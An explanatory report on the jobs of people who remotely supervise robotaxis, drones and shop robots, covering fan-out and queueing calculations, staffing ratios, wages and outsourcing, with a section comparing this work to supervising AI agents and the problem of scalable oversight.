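# Supervising drones, robots and AI agents: the jobs, their automation, and whether AI can oversee AI

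## What supervising a machine involves

Companies that run driverless cars, delivery robots and drones employ people to help those machines remotely. These people work in operations centres that may be in another state or country, and one person often helps many machines. Their jobs are among the first to consist of overseeing autonomous systems, which act without a person steering them from moment to moment.

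Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an explainer from Alphabet's self-driving unit, describes a request for help from one of its cars. The car is on a blocked, narrow street and has to make way for a truck. The driving software does not normally enter private driveways, which leaves it little room, so it sends a request to a remote worker. The worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected around it, and can rewind the video. The worker proposes a path that frees more of the street. The software checks this path against current sensor data and either follows it or rejects it. The software controls the car throughout, including while it waits for the answer.

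The option to refuse matters because a street can change in the few seconds that an answer takes. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote staff to several companies, and six of the seven that replied said that their staff advise the vehicle and do not drive it. Waymo's reply describes a car that held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road cleared, the car reversed to make space, the remote worker proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says that a truck must be safe even if it gets no answer, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

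Supervision of this kind consists of five tasks:

1. Noticing a problem. On the blocked street the driving software did this. No person was watching the car.
2. Sorting it by urgency. Waymo's requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and a collision goes to a separate team. Each request reaches only a worker with a certificate for that type.
3. Working out what is wrong. This is where the camera views and the rewound video come in.
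4. Deciding what to do. The worker and the software share this one, since the worker proposes and the software can decline.
5. Answering for the result. Somebody has to explain a bad outcome to the rider, the police and the regulator, and bear the consequences. Waymo suspends a worker's certificate at once after a mistake, but it is the company that files the crash reports and issues the recalls.

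One of these tasks can fail even when the others succeed. The NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed. The software had sent the right question, but the worker got the third task wrong. The software's ability to reject advice did not help. It can check a proposed path against its sensors, but a wrong answer to a factual question that the sensors have not settled is presumably much harder to catch.

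### The kinds of remote supervision

In *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) found no common set of terms across the fields that use remote staff, and proposed their own. This section uses only four terms, which differ in who moves the machine and who starts the contact.

In remote driving, or teleoperation, a person directly controls a distant machine, so delay is dangerous. Waymo gives its median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A remote driver would have to wait for the picture to arrive and then for the command to reach the car. If each trip took 250 milliseconds, a car at 30 miles per hour would cover about 22 feet in that time. Of the seven companies, only Tesla said in its reply that it allows direct control. It described this as a last resort,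 with the operator starting from a standstill and unable to exceed 10 miles per hour.

In remote assistance, the machine sends a worker a request for information or advice but keeps control of its own movement. The request may include a proposed plan. When a car from Motional, another robotaxi developer, meets a blocked pick-up lane, it stops and sends its plan to a worker. The worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage. May Mobility's staff also approve the vehicle's proposals when these would take it outside its pre-approved behaviour.

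The line between driving and assisting is not always clear. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that lets specially trained workers prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, no one had used it outside training. Tesla's operators can also "nudge" a car a short way forward or back. Anyone who prices or regulates this work should ask what the staff can make the vehicle do, because the job title doesn't show it.

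Continuous monitoring means that a person watches one or more machines and has to spot trouble without waiting for a machine to send a request. In his letter, Markey compared remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects the comparison, because Waymo's workers wait in a common pool, take a request from whichever car sends one, and return to the pool, usually within seconds. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, writes that its remote staff do monitor the fleet but play no part in a car's decisions until it sends a request. The difference is large for staffing, because a person who monitors is busy all the time rather than only when requests come in.

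Moving from continuous monitoring to remote assistance also shifts responsibility for the first of the five tasks, noticing a problem, from the person to the machine. A machine that fails to detect a problem may never request help.

Incident response begins after something has gone wrong on the street. Waymo assigns it to an Event Response Team of its most experienced staff, all in the United States, who deal with collisions, police and towing. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer had to move a Waymo car during a shooting. He took about 30 seconds to get in and nearly another minute, in contact with Waymo, to switch off the autonomous system so he could drive the car into a garage. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote worker called 911 and later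 gave the car directions to the curb. Workers in these incidents deal with frightened or injured people on the company's behalf, and give little driving advice.

### An early labour market for overseeing AI

Christopher Mims's 2019 Wall Street Journal report, *The Next Hot Job: Pretending to Be a Robot*, is an early prediction that supervising robots would become an occupation. Its key number is the "1-to-N ratio" of people to machines. *High Stakes*, Robitzki's account of that report for the news site Futurism, describes a company trying to find out how many robots one operator in an office could manage. Experts thought at the time that self-driving cars and airborne drones should keep one person per machine. Yariv Bash, head of the drone delivery company Flytrex, attributed this to "a really long tail of really weird situations". Practice has since changed, at least for cars. In February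 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for some 3,000 vehicles.

One reason these jobs matter to anyone interested in the oversight of AI is that employers buy the work in hours. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, and Tesla's have about seven and a half hours of active time. Waymo judges its workers by how often they are right and how long they take over each request. An employer offered a machine to do the same work can already count what a person costs and how often a person errs, which is unusual for work that consists mostly of judgement.

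Another reason is that one person supervises many machines, or is expected to. SupplyChainBrain, a trade publication, reports that the delivery company Serve Robotics had one supervisor for every four robots and hoped to reach hundreds of robots per supervisor. Serve's co-founder Ali Kashani says the obstacle is "the oddness of reality." A manager with dozens of software agents at work similarly has to divide their attention among more activity than one person can follow.

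When a robot stops on a pavement or a car blocks a junction, anyone there can also see the failure without an audit. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions a malfunction in Wuhan that left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road. Such failures have a known time and place, and usually a video, so a company can check whether its supervisors, human or AI, handled them well.

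But some serious failures on the road don't look like this. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. A passenger in an earlier incident, in May, recalled seeing construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* adds that a car might enter a closed lane and keep going. Neither report mentions a request to remote staff. The error was obvious to people on the spot, but remote staff who wait for cars to ask for help may not notice anything wrong with a car moving steadily down a freeway.

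### Where AI agents differ

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps. It might search a company's files, write a program, run it and send off the result. An AI overseer is an AI system that checks, approves or stops the work of another AI system. Scalable oversight is researchers' term for the problem of supervising AI systems reliably when their work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to judge unaided.

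A fleet of cars mainly poses the "too plentiful" half of that problem. The remote worker in Michigan gave a wrong answer, but almost any adult can tell whether a school bus has its signals on, given a clear view and a moment to look carefully. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, addresses the harder half. It defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. To study this before such systems exist, it proposes choosing tasks at which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems fail. Non-specialists then try the tasks with the help of an AI system, and researchers check their answers against the specialists'.

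In the paper's trial, people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions from many subjects and time-limited questions about long texts. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had without it. This result is encouraging, but it comes from question-answering with 2022 language models. The experimenters also had the right answers, which someone supervising an agent at work generally does not.

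Suppose a company has an agent match a year of invoices to payments. If the program crashes or repeats the same step for an hour, a supervisor can see that it is stuck, much as with a robot on a pavement. If the agent confuses two suppliers with similar names and finishes the job, the screen shows a completed task and a plausible total. To find the mistake, the supervisor has to go through the matches, which may take nearly as long as doing the work by hand. Verification cost is the time and money it takes to find out whether a piece of work is right. It is close to zero for a stuck robot, but it can be most of the cost of a job that an agent has finished.

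The trouble is with the first of the five tasks. If nobody notices the wrong total, nobody sorts it by urgency, looks for its cause or decides what to do about it. The only task left is answering for the result, which falls to whoever signed off the accounts.

The comparison is also weak because an agent may not have a safe way to stop. A driverless car that is unsure or loses its connection can usually stop or pull over, and the companies design their remote assistance around that fallback. Pausing an agent that is drafting a report does no harm either, but one halfway through a batch of payments may cause problems whether it stops or continues.

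Supervising robots is still of some use as a guide to supervising agents. Some agent work is easy to check, such as a program that has to pass a set of tests, and the cars in the construction zones show that robots can also fail without asking a person for help. The difference is one of degree, but it is large enough that a good record in supervising robots is weak evidence of how well the same methods would catch an agent's plausible mistakes.

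Whether companies will automate supervisory work early is therefore a separate question from whether an AI overseer can reliably supervise another capable AI. Early automation depends on wages, the volume of requests and how many of them are easy, and it can happen without an AI overseer. Waymo writes that its driving software resolves the vast majority of its own requests before a person replies. In those cases the supervised machine has taken over part of the supervisor's job, and nothing independent has checked it. The reliability of an AI overseer depends on how many bad actions it lets through and whether it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the system it is checking. A company could save a good deal of money by automating the work even if its overseer misses the errors that matter most.

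## How many machines one person can supervise

How much a company can save by automating supervision depends on how many supervisors it would otherwise need. Since the early 2000s, researchers who study how people work with robots have had a formula for the maximum number of machines one person can supervise. Real operations tend to stay well below that limit because machines have to wait for a person's attention and problems often affect many of them at once.

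### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can handle, estimated from how long a machine can be left alone and how long each intervention takes. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps making acceptable progress after a person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again. (They prefer to speak of interaction effort, because most of the work happens in the person's head and is hard to time.) Each robot takes up this share of one person's attention:

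share of attention = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

Fan-out is one divided by that share, which comes to:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot runs for ten minutes before it gets stuck, and a person needs 30 seconds to free it. Fan-out is 600 / 30 + 1, or 21 robots. In remote driving the neglect time is close to zero, so fan-out is one.

The "plus one" is the robot the person is currently dealing with, and it should be added only if that robot keeps working during the interaction. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* adds a term for this overlap. A car moves while its driver steers, so the overlap is complete. A factory robot may run for months once it is set up, but it stands still during setup, so the overlap is zero. A robotaxi that has stopped to wait for advice is more like the factory robot. Whether to add the one hardly matters when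 the choice is between 20 and 21 machines per person, but it does matter when the choice is between two and three.

Both inputs are harder to determine than the formula suggests. Neglect time depends on the surroundings as much as on the robot, and Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing the robot down lengthens it. A robotaxi company could also lengthen it by keeping its cars on easy streets.

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance. They put simulated robots at random places, gave each a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or stalled. The results were consistently too long. Video of people at work showed that they redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short errands because they did not trust it with long ones. People who can watch a machine interrupt it more often than it needs. Waymo avoids these extra interruptions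 because its remote workers do not watch the cars between requests, but this also means that none of them will notice a car heading for a dead end.

Interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, catching up on what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Choosing takes longer with 20 robots than with five, and so does catching up if the robots are in very different situations. A supervisor timed with five robots will therefore be slower per robot with 20. A system that hands each worker the next request removes the need to choose, but the worker still has to catch up and may never have seen the robot's street before.

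An employer can also measure fan-out directly, preferably in a simulator. One way is to add robots until the total work done stops rising, but this takes many trials. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving a person more robots than anyone could manage and measuring the average number working at any moment, which takes fewer trials.

### Waiting for a person

The basic formula leaves no room for a robot to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct this for drones (UAVs, or unmanned aerial vehicles) by adding waiting time to interaction time:

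fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the person is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. If the delivery robot above waits 30 seconds for each 30-second intervention, fan-out falls from 21 to 11. If it waits two minutes, fan-out falls to five. Cummings and Mitchell present the corrected figure as a tighter upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles someone can control. Waiting time rises as the person takes on more machines, so a manager cannot assume that a waiting time measured with four drones will hold for 20.

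They tested the idea on 12 people, each of whom supervised four simulated drones that had to attack a series of targets within set time windows. Most had military training or some piloting experience, but none had operated real drones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each worked through two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

The participants used four versions of the planning display, with three people on each:

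- a table of times and targets
- a coloured timeline with the same information
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for relieving them
- the timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds

Drones in trouble waited an average of 81.5 seconds for a solution once a participant had turned to them, 35 seconds when they had to queue, and 263.7 seconds when the participant had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one. Counting the waits reduced the predicted capacity in the busy session by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The reduction was smallest for the most automated version, in which people only had to step in when something was wrong.

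The version with suggestions did badly, and an AI assistant for supervisors could fail in the same way. Between tasks, its users kept improving the schedule on the computer's advice and lost track of the drones. When several difficult problems came up together late in the busy session, their drones waited as long as those of the people with the plain table.

The study had only three people per display, and its simulation ran several times faster than real time, so its measured times don't apply to other work. The finding that unnoticed problems did more harm than queues is more likely to hold. *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, a separate trial with six operators of the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, is consistent with that finding. Five operators broke airspace rules when they had more than one aircraft to manage. They reported tunnel vision while they dealt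 with an error, and trouble when two errors came at once. Other errors went unnoticed.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed markedly worse. The 70% figure is a useful rule of thumb for staffing, but it comes from simulations of vehicle control and should not be treated as a sharp threshold.

### A shared pool is a queue

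Fan-out describes one person supervising a fixed set of machines. Robotaxi companies such as Waymo instead use a shared pool of workers, where requests wait for the next free worker, as calls do at a call centre.

Suppose that 3,000 vehicles each send one request an hour and that each request takes a person 30 seconds. These rates are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, since no company has published its own. The fleet creates 3,000 × 30 = 90,000 seconds, or 25 hours, of work every hour, which keeps 25 people constantly busy. The fan-out formula gives the same answer. Each vehicle needs 30 seconds of attention in every 3,600, so one person can handle 120 vehicles, and 3,000 vehicles need 25 people.

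Twenty-five people would not be enough, though. Requests come at random, and a pool with no slack never catches up after a busy minute. The standard mathematical model of a call centre, in which calls arrive independently at a steady average rate and vary in length, gives these waits for the same load:

| People on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | grows without limit |
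| 26 | 96% | 23 seconds |
| 30 | 83% | 1.5 seconds |
| 36 | 69% | under 0.1 seconds |

A few extra people remove almost all of the waiting, provided that they all share the same pool of vehicles. If each of the 30 people had 100 vehicles of their own, the average wait in the same model would be about two and a half minutes, because one person would often sit idle while another had several vehicles waiting.

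Now suppose requests rise fivefold, to 15,000 an hour, enough to keep 125 people busy. The 70 on duty can answer 8,400 an hour, so the backlog grows by 6,600 an hour. A request sent at the end of the first hour would wait about 47 minutes. If the rate then returned to normal, the pool would need another hour and a quarter to clear the backlog.

That calculation assumes that vehicles keep sending new requests while they wait for an answer. In practice, a stopped vehicle has only one request outstanding, so a fleet of 3,000 could never have 6,600. Within about an hour, the system would settle at roughly 1,680 vehicles moving and 1,320 waiting. The moving vehicles would together send 8,400 requests an hour, which is as many as 70 people can answer. The backlog would be smaller than calculated, but 44% of the fleet would be stopped, possibly in traffic.

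The same pool of 70 copes well with smaller surges. It is busy 36% of the time at the normal request rate, passes the 70% mark when requests roughly double, and runs out of capacity at 2.8 times the normal rate. The queue also shrinks when vehicles resolve their own requests before a person replies, as Waymo says its cars usually do. They can do this only if the situation changes or the software finds a way through.

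### The ratios that Waymo and Pony.ai report

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at a time and 3,000 vehicles, and was providing over 400,000 rides and driving over 4 million miles a week. Its supervision ratio, the number of machines in service per supervisor on duty, was about 43 if the whole fleet counts as in service. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, so each worker-hour supported about 34 rides and 340 miles.

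The 43 vehicles include those that are parked, charging or being cleaned. Assuming a moving car averages 20 miles per hour, 340 miles per worker-hour means about 17 cars in motion for each worker on duty. This is an average over the whole week, and the number will be higher on a Friday evening than at four in the morning.

For hiring, the relevant ratio is about ten vehicles per employee, because keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes at least 294 full-time staff at 40 hours a week, before allowing for leave, sickness and training. The 70 include Waymo's Event Response Team, so fewer than 70 people are answering routine requests. The ratio leaves out the people who clean, charge and recover the cars.

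The largest gap in the public data is the intervention rate. Senator Markey's office asked the seven companies how often their staff intervene, and he told the press that none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo's staffing does limit how high its rate can be. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 people working without pause can answer 8,400 an hour, and the fleet drives about 24,000 miles in that time. They therefore cannot answer more than about one request for every three miles.

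The true rate could be far lower. A footnote in the original letter from Senator Markey's office mentions an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he intervened around 30 times a day. If he worked an eight-hour shift, and if 70 people worked at the same pace today, they would answer about one request every 90 miles. The claim is second-hand and five years old, and the letter notes that it is hard to reconcile with the 21 disengagements Waymo reported for all of 2020, though the two may count different things. But with estimates ranging from one request every three miles to one every 90, the ratio of 43 vehicles per worker is a poor guide to how much help the cars need.

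Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, describes its ratio as a capacity. It had put the figure at up to 20 vehicles per remote assistant when its chief executive, James Peng, said in the *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that he was confident of reaching 30 by the end of that year, meaning that one assistant "will be capable of monitoring 30 vehicles". In the *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from August 2026, its chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, said that the ratio of vehicles to ground and remote staff "has improved significantly", but gave no number. Whether an assistant can monitor 20 vehicles or 30 affects Pony.ai's costs. Its fleet had reached 2,000 vehicles by August 2026, which would need 100 assistants on duty at 20 vehicles each and 67 at 30. The 3,500 vehicles it plans to have by the end of 2026 would need 175 and 117.

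Waymo's figure of 43 and Pony.ai's of 30 measure different things, so they don't show that Waymo's cars need less help. Waymo's is its whole fleet divided by the number of people on duty, while Pony.ai's is a statement about how many cars one person could handle. A company can also raise its ratio without improving its cars, by adding vehicles that stand parked for much of the day or by letting requests wait longer. Serve Robotics' ratio of four delivery robots per supervisor may reflect a cautious early operation as much as how many robots one person can supervise.

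Any company that gives a ratio should also be able to report how many vehicles were moving at the busiest hour, how many requests they sent, and how long the slowest requests waited. A buyer or regulator could use those numbers to work out how much spare capacity the supervisors have. Spare capacity matters more for drones than for cars, because a waiting car can usually stand still, though it holds up some traffic, while a drone in the air is using up its battery. The legal limits on ratios, which a later section covers, partly reflect this difference.

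### When many machines need help at once

The call-centre model works because vehicles normally run into trouble independently of one another. In a correlated failure, many machines need help at the same time for the same reason, so the average request rate is a poor guide to staffing.

On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. They belonged to Apollo Go, the service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. If each had needed five minutes of a person's time, that would have been more than eight hours of work, all needed at once. With one assistant for every 30 vehicles, a fleet of that size would have three or four assistants, who would need over two hours to help every car. It could take even longer, because advice only helps a car whose driving software still works. If the software has failed, someone may have to restart the car remotely or go out and move it.

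When a power cut put out traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars were still able to drive. Their software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the company wrote afterwards that a car may occasionally ask remote staff for confirmation before proceeding. On an ordinary day few signals are dark, so this extra caution causes almost no trouble. During the outage, cars met dark signals all over the affected area and sent more requests than the remote staff could handle. Waiting, which usually helps, did not resolve the problem because the signals had no power.

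An analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that the way a company handles such a surge can make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Images from that Saturday show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, a worker who takes the oldest request first may spend time on a car that cannot move until the one in front of it does. The analysis suggests that treating each vehicle as independent may work poorly here, since somebody has to see the whole jam and decide which car to free first.

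A national pool of staff handles a local surge in requests better than separate local teams do. If 1,000 of the 3,000 vehicles in the earlier example are in one city and requests there rise tenfold, the whole fleet needs 100 people. With 70 on duty, the pool is 30 short. A separate local team with a third of the staff would have 23 people for work that needs 83, leaving it 60 short. Pooling does not protect against a faulty software update that reaches every city on the same night.

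Companies can also try to prevent requests from arising at the same time. In Pony.ai's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Lou described a dispatch system that staggers cars so that they do not all reach the same junction at once, and that warns the whole fleet when it detects a blocked road. He said that ground crews reach a car in trouble "within minutes" and that the cars can drive normally without a network connection, which would matter if a power outage also took down mobile service. These are a company's own claims to its investors, and Lou's example of coping with demand, a busy concert night in Guangzhou, is a milder test than a city without power.

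To cover a fivefold surge in the example, a company would need 55 more people on duty than the 70 it has, and on most days the extra staff would have nothing to do. It could instead take cars off the road early. Seventy people can support about 1,680 vehicles at the higher request rate, and the same number would still be moving if the company did nothing. The other 1,320 will be out of use either way, so it is better to send them somewhere to park before they stop at junctions. The company could also let the software proceed without confirmation during an outage, which would relieve the queue at once but remove a check on a day when the streets are unusually dangerous.

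### Attention and skill when little happens

Supervision can also fail when the operator has too little to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic account of this problem, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial process control and flight decks. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, including watching for the rare moment when the automation fails. She cited vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

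This is one explanation for unnoticed problems in drone experiments, but not the only one, because people in Cummings and Mitchell's study missed more when they were busier. Cummings and Mitchell note that situational awareness can fall under high workload, because too many things compete for attention, and under low workload, because of boredom and complacency. A company that asks one person to watch 30 machines that almost never fail is relying on something people do poorly, whatever fan-out the formula gives.

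Remote assistance largely avoids the vigilance problem, because an alert can interrupt whatever the assistant is doing. But this approach relies on the car to detect when it needs help, a weakness that showed in the construction zones.

Bainbridge also pointed out that an operator who rarely intervenes loses practice, yet has to step in when conditions are abnormal and the task is harder than usual. A pool of assistants does not prevent this loss of skill. As driving software learns to handle the easy requests, people will receive fewer requests, and those they do receive will be more unusual.

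If an emergency happens once in 10 million miles (again an assumed rate), Waymo's fleet, driving 4 million miles a week, would have one every two and a half weeks. Spread evenly over 294 workers, that is about one every 14 years for each worker. In a specialist team of 30, each member would handle one about every 17 months, which is a good reason to have a group like Waymo's Event Response Team. Even then, most of the team's practice has to come from simulated cases.

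Preparing for a surge makes this worse. If the company in the earlier example kept 125 people on duty for a normal load that needs 25, each would be busy 20% of the time and get a fifth as much practice per hour as someone fully occupied. It could use the spare hours for drills on recorded incidents, or give the reserve staff other work that they can drop at short notice. Both are cheaper than leaving people idle, but the company would also need to test whether staff can drop the other work quickly enough, ideally with an unannounced simulated blackout in the middle of a shift.

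## The supervision jobs and what they pay

The number of supervisors a company can afford to keep in reserve depends on how much they cost, which few companies disclose. In letters to Senator Markey in early 2026, seven companies described their remote staff's licences, training and drug policies, but none gave a wage. The best-documented wages for this kind of work are those of people who look after shelf-stacking robots in Japanese convenience stores, largely because the employer advertised the job on Twitter before the work moved to Manila.

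### Robotaxi and truck assistants

At some companies, robotaxi assistants answer requests from passengers as well as from cars. According to Waymo's letter, applicants need a driving licence and at least five years of clean driving, and must pass drug, colour-vision and spatial-recognition tests. New staff practise on recordings of real events before their certification tests. Typical shifts last nine hours and start at 5 a.m., 1 p.m. or 9 p.m. Assistants may not bring personal devices onto the work floor, and they retrain every six months. Anyone who feels tired can log out at once, because the system passes the work to someone else.

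Other robotaxi companies ask for much the same. Tesla employs its assistants directly in Austin and Palo Alto. It looks for people with ride-hailing or similar experience and limits them to five working days in a row. Motional trains its staff in Las Vegas for about 60 days. May Mobility, which has a small team in Ann Arbor, Michigan, is the most demanding. It requires experience in remote operations and strongly prefers a degree in a related field, though a company that needed hundreds of assistants would probably have to drop that preference. May Mobility's assistants get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

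Aurora's truck assistance specialists are employees in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh. Interiano writes that they can earn an annual bonus and shares. They need five years of driving history, and some are commercially licensed drivers who used to operate Aurora's own vehicles. They work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four a week, for an average of 42 hours. Twelve hours is a long time to stay alert for occasional requests, but none of the seven companies gave error rates by hour of the shift.

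*China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Wong's article for the business site KrASIA, gives the fullest account of the daily work and quotes several assistants at Pony.ai. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025 and the cars pulled over, Yu Fei spent several hours checking that each had stopped safely and calling the passengers still inside. On a quieter, ordinary day, Lan Zhi might call one rider about an unfastened seat belt and another about forgotten earphones, then guide a car away from a road that a traffic officer has closed.

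Much of this work is customer service. One angry caller was on a first driverless ride and had been frightened by a normal U-turn in fast traffic. Another passenger wanted to be dropped off nearer a shopping mall because of heavy rain. Calls like these have taken up more of the day as the cars have learned to pass parked vehicles and street-cleaning trucks by themselves.

New hires at Pony.ai spend about a month in training and then typically six months working under one experienced colleague. They have to learn local roads and pick-up points, and Yu, who had studied art, drew maps to memorise them. Pony.ai wants 3,500 vehicles by the end of 2026, and an assistant had to start seven months earlier, by about the end of May, to be working alone by then. The apprenticeship also takes up the time of the staff best able to answer difficult requests.

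Wong's interviewees are all current staff and most have been promoted, so the article probably gives a rosier picture than former employees would. It does not mention pay.

### Drone flight coordinators

In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules, known as Part 108, under which a flight coordinator would oversee many drones flying beyond anyone's line of sight. Automation would do the routine flying, and the coordinator would give high-level commands when something went wrong. AIN's aviation trade report *Drone Industry Faces Talent Crunch as BVLOS Rules Near Finish Line* relies mainly on James McDanolds, who runs the drone school at Sonoran Desert Institute in the United States.

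McDanolds did an early version of the job at Flirtey, a delivery company in Nevada, where his team had permission to fly up to ten drones at night. He says they had to switch from thinking like pilots to thinking like air traffic controllers. They had to sequence aircraft, follow several missions at once, and handle an emergency without losing track of the other flights. The commercial drone licence, Part 107, covers none of this, and McDanolds knows of no formal training route for coordinators.

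He proposes training in two stages. Colleges would teach the licence, ground-station work and handling several drones, and employers would then train people for their own operations. Part 108 would make employers responsible for training in any case. A student can take the licence test for $150 to $275, while the institute's 80-week degree costs about $24,000. The licence test and an employer's own training look like the safer choice for now, because the coordinator's duties are still so unsettled.

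McDanolds puts commercial drone pilots at roughly $50,000 to $68,000 a year and flight operations managers at up to six figures. He gives no figure for coordinators, who might expect pay between the two. Maintenance technicians, whom he considers scarcer than pilots, start at $60,000 to $70,000 and can reach $90,000.

### Shop robots: Telexistence and Astro Robotics

Telexistence is a Tokyo company whose robots restock shelves from the back rooms of convenience stores. Software controls most of the restocking. If a robot drops a can, a person puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to help recover it.

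In May 2022 the company advertised for part-time operators to do this from an office in central Tokyo. SoraNews24, a news site about Japan, reported that the job paid 1,450 yen an hour, rising to as much as 1,800 yen between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. Operators would work nine-hour shifts on at least four days a week, weekends and holidays included. Applicants needed no IT background but had to be familiar with VR. Several online commenters asked why they should commute to an office for a remote job.

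By December 2023, the start-up Astro Robotics had more than 30 people in Metro Manila controlling robots in Japan under an exclusive partnership with Telexistence, according to Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023). Astro Robotics' president, Juan Paolo Villonco, still called the operation a pilot project. The technology news site Rest of World visited in 2025, and an extract from its report, reprinted by Human Progress, describes around 60 workers monitoring the robots day and night. By then, Telexistence had put robots in more than 300 stores.

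Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, a summary of the same report, describes workers who earn $250 to $315 a month and step in about 4% of the time. A full-time month of 173 hours at Telexistence's 2022 base rate would have paid about 251,000 yen, or $1,980 at the exchange rate then. The Manila wage is 13% to 16% of that, or 15% to 19% at 150 yen to the dollar, which is closer to the 2025 rate.

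A company buying this service will probably pay more than $315 a month, because the supplier also has to cover its offices, equipment, managers and profit. Fortune (2024) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry took in a projected $35.4 billion in 2023 and has employed over 1.3 million people. That is about $27,000 in revenue per worker per year, compared with Astro's annual wages of $3,000 to $3,780. The industry average includes better-paid work than watching robots, so the markup on this service is surely smaller than that gap.

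Cheap labour is one reason for the move, and a shortage of workers in Japan is another. Villonco says it is hard to find anyone there willing to stack shelves. Projections suggest that in 20 years Japan will have almost 15 million fewer people of working age (Gioino, 2026, *‘No one’s raising their hand’*). The country has also been cautious about letting in more foreign workers, and robots let it use the labour of operators who stay in Manila.

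The number of robots each worker manages is the most useful figure for staffing, but also the least certain. *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*, a retelling of the Rest of World report by the trade site Outsource Accelerator, says each worker manages up to 50 robots at once. The Human Progress extract does not include this claim, and other retellings cannot confirm it because they rely on the same report.

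A staff of 60 working 40-hour weeks can keep about 14 people on duty around the clock. If each of 300 stores has one robot, that makes about 21 robots for each person on duty. Fifty robots per person could be the maximum on a quiet shift, but it is unlikely to be the average.

The 4% figure is another reason for doubt, depending on what it means. If each robot needs a person for 4% of its running time, 50 robots would occupy two people full-time (50 × 0.04 = 2). Even 21 robots would keep one person busy 84% of the time, above the 70% at which performance tends to suffer. If the robots instead fail on 4% of the items they move, one person might manage 50, provided each recovery is quick. Anyone planning a similar operation would need to know the number of interventions per hour and how long each takes.

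The pay is about what a Manila call-centre agent earns, though the work takes more technical skill than older outsourced jobs such as content moderation. Outsource Accelerator also mentions cybersickness, a kind of motion sickness that VR headsets can cause, and job insecurity, since the data the robots gather may be used to train the workers' replacements. Jose Mari Lanuza of the Sigla Research Center, a Manila think tank, says IT firms are "in a race to the bottom" for cheap labour.

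### Humanoid and pavement robots

Most people who operate humanoid robots and robot arms today control their movements directly rather than supervise them. The Los Angeles Times article *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) profiles Fernando Flores, a "senior robotic pilot" at the San Francisco start-up Encord. He can spend eight hours a day steering a pair of robot arms to pour the same cup of coffee hundreds of times. He deletes attempts that spill, and says the repetition can cause discomfort. Encord sells the recorded movements to robot makers and charges up to $1,000 per hour for such data. The article does not give Flores's pay.

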